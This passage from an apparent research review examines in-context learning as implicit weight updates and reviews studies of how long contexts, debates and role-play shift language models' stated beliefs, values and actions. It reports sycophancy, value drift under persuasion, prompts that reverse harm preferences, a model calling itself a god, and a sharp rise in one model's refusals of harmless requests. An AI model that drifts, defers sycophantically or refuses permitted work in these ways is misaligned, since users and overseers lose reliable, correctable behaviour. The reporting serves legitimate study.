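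A model can therefore fail to use a representation after one prompt and use it after another, as Lepori and colleagues' definition allows. Their conclusion about the older models was too pessimistic as a forecast. But the fix required solved problems, and an agent that meets a new structure in its work may have none. On the evidence so far, we should not expect a model to apply a structure to a new task just because we can find that structure in its activations.

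### Writing the structure down

For now, models use a new ontology better when it is written in words than when it exists only in their activations. The Gemini results are the clearest evidence, since the rule was the same in both conditions and performance went from very poor to near-perfect once the map was written out. One possible reason is that the new structure forms in late layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest making it available to earlier layers, and text does this automatically because every token the model writes goes back through the whole network.

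But the experimenters wrote the map in that experiment, so it was complete and correct. A model that writes its own map will sometimes get it wrong, as the Gemini models did when they described the walks, and later steps can build on a wrong description just as easily.

None of these experiments reaches the third grade of change either, where the old vocabulary cannot express the discovery. The models learned new relations between familiar words but did not have to invent a new unit, as the clinic's assistant must when it separates people from files.

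Even so, the experiments suggest how the assistant might fail. Without the audit report, it could notice that appointments under record 4471 follow two separate patterns and become good at predicting the next one. When someone then asks whether the patient can have penicillin, it might still answer as though there were one patient, because it doesn't apply the pattern to that question. If it writes "record 4471 covers two people", it can use that discovery in everything it does for the rest of the session, including deciding whom to protect. A supervisor could also read that sentence, whereas finding the discovery in the activations would require access to them and some idea of what to look for.

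## Is in-context learning a hidden form of gradient descent?

The grid experiments show that a context can reorganise a model's representations, but not by what process. If the process amounted to gradient descent, the gradualist argument might still apply to a model with frozen weights. Reading a document would be a short run of training, whose results would last as long as the document stayed in context. Several groups proposed something like this in late 2022, starting from a task far simpler than conversation.

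### Fitting a line inside a context

In linear regression, a learner is given inputs with their outputs and looks for weights w such that w · x gives the right output for every input x. Suppose a context gives the output 2 for the input (1, 0) and the output 3 for (0, 1), and the model must predict the output for (1, 1). The weights w = (2, 3) fit both examples, so the answer is 5.

A conventional program could find w by gradient descent on the squared error. With N cases, one step is

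Δw = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) xᵢ

If the program starts at w = (0, 0) with η = 2, the step is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), and its answer to the query is 5. One step is enough only because the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles.

An attention layer can get to 5 without computing w. It scores each earlier token by how well it matches the query, then adds up the tokens' values, weighted by those scores. If the score is the dot product of the two inputs, and each token's value is its own output, the layer computes 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. Gradient descent does the same arithmetic in a different order, adding up the cases to get w before applying it to the query.

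Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built such a layer by hand, then trained small attention-only networks on regression problems to see whether training would produce the same solution. A single trained layer ended up almost identical to one step of gradient descent. Networks with several layers behaved like several steps and learned a correction that made them better than plain gradient descent. To get this match, the researchers left out the softmax, which turns an ordinary attention layer's scores into positive proportions that sum to one. They suspected that language models learn in context by similar means, but expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

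Even for regression, algorithms other than gradient descent can describe in-context learning well. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step, and can also work towards the exact solution one case at a time. They trained transformers on regression problems and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. On data without noise, a 16-layer network agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which finds the w with the smallest total squared error, and much less closely with a single gradient step. The best match changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data, and large networks came to behave like Bayesian estimators.

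### From regression to language

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to two language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Leaving out the softmax again, they showed that attending to examples in the prompt has the same algebraic form as adding a change ΔW to a layer's weights. They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, training a finished model further on new examples. Both methods used the same examples, at most 32 for each of six classification tasks.

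In-context learning corrected more than 85% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes.

The overlap in corrected cases is weaker evidence than it first appears. On one sentiment test, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. In-context learning got right about 92% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected, which is what we would expect from any method with 92.7% accuracy. On four of the other five tests the overlap was higher than the accuracy, so the two methods may be somewhat alike. But if they were the same procedure, their accuracy on the sentiment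 test should not differ by 19 points.

The similarity scores have problems too. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 on the measure that Dai and colleagues used, if the changes are large enough. The measure rescales the activations before comparing them, which leaves a shared component in both changes. After removing the rescaling, they found that networks with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored about as well as the trained model.

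Deutch and colleagues also point out that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, while gradient descent updates a layer using an error signal that comes back through all the later layers. They designed a version of gradient descent that respects the order of the forward pass, and it resembled in-context learning more closely. Without the rescaling, the average score rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

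Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it carry out gradient descent on its context, which the regression papers prove. The second is that ordinary pre-training on text produces such weights, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found little support for it. The regression networks were trained only on sequences of regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In the hand-built construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices are zero, and the matrices in Meta's LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. The construction also contains the factor η/N, and nobody has explained how a trained network would adjust it when the number of examples changes.

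Their most direct argument is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages the examples' gradients. When the researchers put eight examples into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably more than when the same model was trained on the examples one after another. Fine-tuning on eight examples classified news stories with only 42% accuracy, and it needed hundreds of examples to perform comparably to in-context learning with a few. Shen and colleagues call the general equivalence an open hypothesis and allow that a weaker one may hold for only some tasks.

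So the same documents could affect the clinic's assistant differently depending on whether it read the audit report before or after a pile of old correspondence.

### A context as a temporary change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) asked whether some change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context, rather than which algorithm a model runs. They proved that such a change exists for almost any transformer-type network.

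A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, the attention layer passes a vector to a feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The derivation uses these symbols:

- x is the query token, the one from which the model is about to predict the next.
- Y is the context whose effect we want to replace.
- A is the vector that attention passes on for x when Y is absent.
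- δA is the change in that vector when Y is present.
- ΔW is the change to W that we are looking for.

With the context, the feed-forward network computes W(A + δA). Without it, a changed matrix would have to give the same result:

(W + ΔW) A = W (A + δA)

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves ΔW A = W δA. One solution is

ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ / |A|²

where Aᵀ is A written as a row and |A|² is its squared length. To check it, multiply both sides by A. Since AᵀA = |A|², the right-hand side becomes W δA, as required.

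This ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. It adds W δA to the output in proportion to how much of the input lies along A. Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and has no effect on inputs at right angles to A. They call such changes implicit because W itself never changes. The model runs its ordinary forward pass, and the output is the same as if someone had changed W and removed the context.

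Take the simplest possible weights, the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose attention passes on A = (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it, so δA = (0, 1). Then W δA is also (0, 1), |A|² is 1, and

ΔW = (0, 1)ᵀ (1, 0) / 1

This is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as the context did, and sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), as before.

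The formula is exact, and in a 10-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues had trained on regression, the layers' outputs with the context matched their outputs with the implicit updates to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in a text and to transformer blocks closer to those in common use, and also tested it on regression.

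*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence between prompts and weight changes to actual language models, including Google's Gemma 3. In these models, attention's output also bypasses the feed-forward network and is added to the network's result, so an exact match requires changing a set of scaling factors as well as the feed-forward weights. In one test, the prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers deleted the prompt, applied the implicit updates and had Gemma generate the text. At high numerical precision, it chose the same words as the original model with the prompt. At the lower precision that companies commonly use, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised the match to 100%.

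### What the equivalence leaves out

The implicit update is different for each query token, whereas training produces one set of weights that is used for all queries. Suppose that, in the same toy network, a second query gives A = (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. Its update is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which differs from the one we calculated before. Adding both updates to W gives the right output for both queries. But suppose a third query gives (1, 1) whether or not the context is there. Any matrix that sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1) must send their sum, (1, 1), to (2, 2), so it gets the third query wrong. No single change to W can therefore reproduce the context's effect on all three queries.

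In the Mars test, Goldwaser and colleagues therefore had to recalculate the updates for every token Gemma wrote. Each calculation began by running the model with the full context to see what the answer should be. A single update can approximate many of these, and companies could in principle write it into the weights, but that would be training, and the weights would no longer be frozen.

The update also disappears with the context, because δA is zero without Y, and so is ΔW. If a summary replaces the text, the update depends on the summary instead.

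Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. It therefore can't show that a model learns well from its context, or learns at all. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly note, about their own version, that a weight change reproducing the effect of a context doesn't prove that the model follows the corresponding learning procedure.

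The objection about order does not refute the equivalence either. If a different order of examples changes the output, it also changes δA, and therefore the implicit update. The equivalence holds in every such case because it describes whatever the forward pass computed, whether or not that computation was sensible.

### Is the update a gradient step?

Dherin and colleagues do connect their updates to gradient descent. If the context arrives one token at a time, each token adds to the implicit update. They show that each addition has the form of a gradient step, with step size 1/|A|² and a loss that changes from token to token.

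Dherin and colleagues also say that the gradient descent form implies little. Any sequence of additions can be written as gradient descent if one may choose a new loss at each step. Suppose a number W goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, with a step size of 1. For the first move, the loss −2W has a gradient of −2, and subtracting that from 3 gives 5. For the second, the loss W has a gradient of 1, and subtracting that from 5 gives 4. Dherin and colleagues think the important part is what the gradient measures, which is how much each new token changes the output of attention.

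The researchers recover an ordinary loss only in a special case, where the attention layer has no softmax, the feed-forward network is a single matrix, and they choose the weights by hand, as von Oswald and colleagues did. The implicit updates then add up to exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples. The researchers consider such an analysis intractable for general networks, so their result shows that a transformer could learn this way, but not that a given language model does.

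Their experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning. They gave a transformer trained on regression more and more examples in its context, calculating the implicit weight update each time. Separately, they fine-tuned the same feed-forward weights on the same examples. The error on new queries fell similarly under both methods, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Algebra alone does not guarantee this result, because an arbitrary sequence of updates would not have reduced the error. But the network had been trained on in-context regression, where the resemblance was already well established, and Shen and colleagues found clear differences in a comparable test on LLaMA.

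In a further experiment, the implicit update changed less with each new example and eventually settled. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, the updates never settled. The first result looks like learning that converges, which a gradualist could take as some support. But the examples in each context all followed one fixed rule, and an audit report is a case where the rule changes.

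The size of the implicit weight update depends on how far the context moves the vector A, so η doesn't limit it as it does in training. In the 2-by-2 example, one entry of ΔW is 1, as large as any entry of W. Many models rescale the vector to a standard length before the multiplication, which limits the change, but the context could still turn the vector into any other of that length, including its exact opposite.

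### Where would the feedback come from?

Even if a language model does run something like gradient descent on its context, the gradualist argument also needs a score that gets worse when the model applies its values badly. In the regression example, the score comes from the solved cases. If the first output in the context is mistakenly −2 instead of 2, the same gradient step gives w = (−2, 3), and the answer to the query is 1. The procedure cannot detect the error, because the context is its only standard of correctness.

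The assistant in the clinic could have the same problem. Suppose its context includes thirty letters it wrote before the audit, all treating record 4471 as one patient. A learner that fits its context would take those letters as correct examples. The audit report, which shows that the record covers two people, would be evidence against them and might outweigh them. But the implicit loss may be low even if the next letter goes to the wrong person.

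The regression work gives some support to the gradualist reply that the effects of training carry over to what a model does within a context. Von Oswald and colleagues describe learning on two time scales. Slow changes to the weights over many problems prepare the network to adapt quickly to each new one, and the fast learning gets its objective from the slow learning. In their experiments, the trained layer still matched gradient descent when the inputs were of a different size from those in training, so a learned way of learning can work outside the conditions that produced it.

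This is the best case for extending the gradualist argument to frozen weights, and it may be partly right. But in regression, squared error means the same thing in every problem, so a network that has learned to reduce it can keep reducing it on new numbers. In the clinic, the audit changes what "protect the patient" requires, so the assistant may need to have been trained on cases where the unit to protect changed.

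Von Oswald and colleagues call a network like theirs a mesa-optimiser, meaning that training has produced an optimiser inside it. The inner objective was squared error because they had trained the network on squared error. For a language model, nobody has written down what the inner objective would be. Dherin and colleagues derive a loss that exists for every prompt, but outside the special case it doesn't correspond to any recognisable goal, let alone to acting well.

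### Values from examples in the prompt

A context can supply a model's values even though it doesn't score them. The clearest evidence is that developers used to make assistants this way. A base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, only continues documents. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a team at Anthropic turned one into a basic assistant in 2021 without changing its weights. The team put fourteen conversations before the user's request, each showing an assistant that behaved helpfully, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

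Developers now rely on post-training, but researchers have continued to study the older method of prompting base models with examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which uses such examples to align the models. The results looked promising, but a follow-up study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), pointed out that they covered only a few base models and a test set made by the URIAL researchers. The follow-up compared URIAL with fully post-trained models. It also connected the method to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gets all its abilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning only makes them easier to access.

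More recent work tries to choose better examples or to choose the values. *RIDE* (2025) improves alignment by rewriting the style of the example answers. *PICACO* (2025) aims to align a model with several values at once, using instructions and example conversations without fine-tuning. One of its prompts lists values that the model's responses should always reflect, then shows conversations. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses a few examples to steer a model towards chosen values. It cites earlier work that did this for medical triage with instructions alone, covering six ethical and moral attributes. A clinic could use the same approach to set how much weight its assistant gives to urgency or fairness, for example.

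Demonstrations in a prompt work just as well for teaching bad values. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the same harmful answers raised misconduct on unrelated questions by about 30 percentage points more when the prompt presented them as demonstrations than as evidence about a third party.

So values can change while the weights stay frozen, and someone who notices that a model's values no longer fit its world model can intervene through the context. After the audit, a supervisor could add three example conversations in which the assistant handles a merged record correctly by asking, before it changes anything, which of the two people has the allergy. This would restore some of the feedback that the gradualist argument relies on, but someone has to understand the new situation and add the examples before the assistant acts. Examples written before the audit could do harm,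 because they would show a careful assistant protecting patients by guarding their records.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, studied the case where a model's training data is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that the model can then efficiently identify the right task from examples in its context, even when the input looks quite unlike the training data. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. If this also holds for values, fourteen conversations indicate which of the many kinds of behaviour in the pre-training text the model should continue, rather than teaching it helpfulness.

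That would help explain why so few examples are enough, and it would change what we should expect in the clinic. A model that had learned to care for patients from three examples would know only what those examples had in common, which might be the records. If it instead used the examples to pick out the general concept of a patient, which it already had from pre-training, its values would have a good chance of surviving the audit.

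## Do values shift when beliefs shift during a long context?

Anthropic's team put fourteen conversations in front of a base model to get a helpful assistant. Most of the text in a long context isn't there to shape the model's behavior. An agent collects documents, search results, arguments with other agents and its own earlier replies, and any of these may change what it treats as true. Its values could then stay the same, adjust sensibly to the new facts, or change in ways the facts don't justify. Telling these apart requires measuring beliefs and values separately, before and after the agent reads the material. Most experiments so far measure only one, and researchers often use the word "belief" for both.

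### Talking and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the question again. They recorded its stated belief, either as a choice between two opposed statements or as a rating from 0 to 100, and its behaviour, meaning the option it picked when carrying out a task. For example, a model might state support for veganism and then book a table at a steakhouse. Another model judged which stance each action implied.

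In the talking condition, two models from different families discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse). The discussion lasted ten rounds. In some runs both models argued their own side, and in others one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy.

In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects like gun control and single-use plastics. The model was instructed only to summarize the text, although some of the books, such as *The Conservative Mind*, are arguments. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model's statement or action changed sides.

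| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

The share of cases in which GPT-5's statements changed rose from 54.7% to 72.7% when the other model used facts and research to persuade it. Grok 4's statements changed most after it read text from the side it had opposed. The models' statements changed less when they researched a subject on the web instead of reading a long text, and GPT-5's changed in only 1.7% of cases. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries.

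The paper's results section describes the changes in statements and actions as partly misaligned, which fits the numbers better than the abstract's description of them as aligned. In the debates, GPT-5's statements moved more than its actions, and the reverse was true for Claude. Statements changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on. The choice of persuasion technique had a statistically significant effect on statements but not on actions. Even where the two rates are close, as with Claude after reading, the same questions may not have moved in both. Long contexts do change actions, but changes in a model's statements are a poor guide to which actions will change.

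For the ratings, the researchers counted movement towards the other side as positive:

d = s · (y_after − y_before)

Here s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above, so a model that goes from 30 to 55 scores +25, and one that goes from 30 to 10 scores −20. GPT-5 averaged 29.2 in the debates, so many of its changes were more than a small step across the midpoint. But the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed, and we should expect less movement on questions where all the models start from the same firm answer.

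Although the paper's title refers to "beliefs", the experiment is largely about stated values, since whether to ban single-use plastics or answer a risky request is mainly a question about what is good. To test whether new beliefs caused the shift, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences in a text that were most closely related to each survey question. On a smaller set of conservative texts, Grok's answers shifted in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the text's general framing caused most of the shift. They acknowledge that their method finds sentences on the same subject as the question, which may not be the ones that make the argument.

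If they are right, Grok's stated values moved without much new information about guns or plastics. This failure differs from an ontological crisis, which starts with a new description of the world. After a day of reading an insurer's letters about costs, the clinic's assistant might give patients' comfort less weight, even though it had learned nothing new about any of them.

### Drift without persuasion

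Some of this movement may occur without persuasion. In the simulated debates of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), about half the agents changed sides when the prompt left their starting position unstated, and much of the movement also occurred when agents had no one to argue with. Restating the position in one line sharply reduced the movement. The record of their own earlier turns kept agents from changing sides, because movement returned when the researchers removed those turns from the context. These findings cast more doubt on the reading results than on the debates in which each model argued for its own side for ten rounds.

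Other experiments found less drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles and compared the values they expressed in their first two conversations with those over their whole history. Only 6.4% of them changed, even in the least stable model under the stricter of two criteria. The models had more trouble representing moderate profiles in the first place, and many of these moved towards traditional values.

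Values that come from a prompt seem to weaken as a conversation goes on. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models to express strong or very low benevolence, and over 100 turns both settings drifted towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes something similar in conversations where nobody steered the assistant. The model expressed its values strongly in the first turn and then moved to a milder level, closer to the user's. The clinic's instruction to protect patients also sits at the start of a growing context, so it might lose force in the same way. Training has presumably given the model some concern for patients as well, and these experiments don't show how long that lasts.

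### A direction for truth that turns over

A model can change its answer without changing anything we would call a belief, so some researchers look at activations instead. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with yes/no questions that have known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The researchers gave Gemma 3 each question with "Yes" already filled in as its reply, then with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates true answers from false ones. The weights define a direction in activation space, and an answer's position along it is its "factuality" score, φ.

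To follow this over a conversation, they used a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

For each question qᵢ, aᵢ⁺ is the true answer and aᵢ⁻ the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation moves those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that the activations now place the false answers where the true ones used to be.

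In the first test, a user tells the model that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples follow. The margin on new science questions became negative within those few turns. So did the margin for an "ethics" direction, which the researchers had fitted in the same way to yes/no questions about right and wrong. The factuality direction might track whichever answer the model is supposed to give at the moment, which is normally the true one, so the researchers did not conclude that Gemma's beliefs about science or ethics had changed. They fitted the factuality direction again with opposite-day questions included, so that it had to separate truth from falsehood whatever the model was supposed to say.

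Even this more robust direction reversed in two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

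Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as if Gemma had produced the replies. A live version of the consciousness conversation gave similar results. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representation swung back and forth as the speaker changed. An added exchange at the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, partly undid the change.

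Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. After Gemma appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the representation of related facts hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. Model size also mattered. The representation also reversed in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, but it barely changed in the 4-billion-weight version.

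The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They fitted a separate direction for this at the token before the answer. With nothing else in the context, steering along it made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to say no to questions about chakras, while its effect on questions about consciousness stayed the same. A correction tuned on short prompts could therefore push a model the wrong way in a long conversation, even if it had worked in a different long conversation.

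This is weak evidence about values. The ethics direction reversed only on opposite day, when the user had asked for reversed answers, and it was the kind of direction the researchers distrusted. The longer conversations tested only factuality. A reversed probe reading also doesn't show that the truth is missing from the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) could still recover it from models that had to lie to a rival in a game, using a probe fitted to both honest and dishonest situations.

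### Conversations that settle

When two copies of a model talk for long enough with no task, their conversations often converge on similar themes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies of Claude tended to move towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language, and called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many different starting points.

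Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using seven models. Some debates were between two copies of one model, and others were between different models. A separate program converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, so that the researchers could trace a conversation as a path. Copies of the same model ended in a region distinct from every other model's, even when nobody had assigned them a side.

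To measure how far one model pulls another, Ko and Geiping compared where each ends up alone and in company. If s_A is the end point of model A talking to itself, s_B the same for B, and m_A the end point of A talking to B, the pull on A is

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Suppose end points are single numbers, and A alone ends at 0 while B alone ends at 10. If A ends at 3 when it talks to B, the pull on A is 0.3. If B ends at 8, the pull on B is 0.2, and they finish 5 apart instead of 10. In the experiment, the distance between partners shrank by 23.6% on average. The average pull on GPT-4.1 nano was 0.665, but on Claude Haiku it was only 0.266. Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do.

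Opinions followed a less regular pattern than style. After every turn, the model rated its position on a fixed five-point questionnaire. Gemini, GPT and Qwen mostly moved towards neutral, some GPT models assigned to oppose a policy came to support it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Two Grok speakers on opposite sides could sound alike and still disagree. Since the 384 numbers describe the text and not the activations that produced it, an attractor here is mainly a way of talking and doesn't show that a model's values have settled.

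Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured beliefs and moral views after the same conversations, so their study bears more directly on whether the two change together. They let two copies of a model exchange 60 messages with no task, then put the finished conversation in the context and gave the model surveys that psychologists use on people. Of the seven models, four reached spiritual bliss, usually in the first half of the conversation, and six completed the surveys.

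After the conversations, these models' beliefs about both the world and morality had shifted. They rated the world as better and safer, and they agreed less often that nature works mechanically and more often that nature is conscious and that truth and morality are relative. The framing prompt that opened each dialogue caused some of these shifts by itself, but the full dialogue changed more answers.

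A model's theory of morality can shift without a matching shift in how it handles dangerous requests. After models became more morally relativist, the share of safe responses to a set of 300 dangerous requests rose in every model that had room to improve. Grok also became about six times as likely to refuse harmless requests, but Gemini and DeepSeek did not. The dialogues' spiritual content may have little to do with the safety gains, because a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Gains were larger after dialogues that reached bliss, but most of those dialogues came from different models than the ones that didn't. Lopez-Sola and colleagues add that a model's survey answers may not match whatever guides it elsewhere.

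### What a model would trade for what

A model's valuations are harder to fake than its survey answers because researchers infer them from a series of choices. The model repeatedly chooses between pairs of outcomes, and researchers assign each outcome a number so that the numbers best explain the choices. These numbers are a rough version of the utility function in de Blanc's problem.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) fitted such numbers to 50 outcomes for five models. They changed only the task in which the choice came up (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script or no task at all), without arguing with the model or giving it a character. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.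 If a model writing a news article treated one life in one country as worth ten in another, a typical change of task would turn the ten into about 25 or about four. Rewording the prompt had a far smaller effect.

Part of this may depend on whose values the model is expressing. The video script requires it to speak as the user, and a good ghostwriter keeps their own views out of a client's script. But the model's beliefs about the world did not change between tasks, so here too the valuation changed without a new belief to justify it.

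In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found something inside the network close to the fixed scoring rule r = w · h, used earlier to model how values are applied. They fitted weights w that predict how much a model prefers a task from the activations the task produces. On unseen tasks, the predictions for Gemma 3 correlated with its actual preferences at about 0.87. Adding w to the activations for one of two tasks and subtracting it from those for the other could raise the chance that the model chose the first from about 1% to about 99%.

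The same w still worked when the context changed the model's preferences. Normally, it rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones. After a prompt that told the model to be evil, it rated them 1.15 points above. A comparison program that used only the text did not reverse its ratings, so the prompt's wording probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

This both supports and weakens the gradualist argument. A context can reorganise the activations and still leave the scoring rule with something to score, and the value machinery stays connected to the model's concepts, as we would expect from the premise about shared concepts. But what the rule scores highly can reverse even though every weight is frozen. Gilg and colleagues also found that the direction separates true statements from false ones. A language model may therefore not keep "true" and "good" fully separate, and a shift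 in one could easily look like a shift in the other.

None of these teams changed a fact that a value depends on and then checked whether the model's choices changed accordingly. For the clinic, that would mean measuring how the assistant trades off one patient's safety against another's before and after it reads the audit report. A sensible assistant would start to weigh two people where it had weighed one record, and its other trade-offs would stay the same.

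### Agreement and role-play

One objection to all these results is that the models are merely being sycophantic, going along with a user's views at the expense of good judgment. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models do this to please the user. They took factual questions that four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models changed their answers more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference.

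The models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and half of these suggestions were correct. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy, which also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. On questions of fact, then, deference to a user looks like ordinary learning from context that gives one source too much weight.

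They found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces moral or social sycophancy, such as endorsing a user's view of their own conduct, so the result doesn't apply to values. GPT-5's answers to moral dilemmas may have shifted partly because of sycophancy, but that explanation is weaker for the reading condition, where nobody in the conversation had stated an opinion.

The other objection is that the model is playing a part. Lampinen and colleagues favour this reading of their own results, since representations that switch back and forth with each speaker in an argument look more like role-play than belief. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a model can write a story about the sun without playing a character in it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested the idea with characters whose beliefs were wrong by modern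 standards, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". Prompts and in-context examples got Llama 3.3 to speak as these people, but a truth probe still classified most of their false beliefs as false.

Changing the weights could alter a model's beliefs more deeply. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning a model to play a character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Narrow fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave broadly raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, that model defended such claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for models playing characters.

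The two studies reached different conclusions about how far context alone can move a model's representation of truth. They used different models and fitted their probes differently, and the subject may also matter. A model might treat a conversation as evidence about whether language models have experiences, but not about whether the aether exists. That can't explain why the representation flipped on the chakra questions, though. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same conversations.

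Role-play is not a reassuring explanation, because in the debates and the reading experiments the models changed their choices of action as well as what they said. Deleting an allergy note has the same effect whether or not the assistant is role-playing.

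## Does context change a model's values or select another character?

A language model may be role-playing all the time, even when it is being helpful. If so, a conversation that seems to change the model's values may only have changed which character it is playing. Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model, where a persona is a character, with traits, beliefs and goals, that a language model can simulate.

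Pre-training teaches a network to continue text by or about real people, fictional characters and machines, and doing this well means predicting how each of them would act. In one example, a base model continues a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model writes that David has been pursuing the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then elicits and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users normally interact with.

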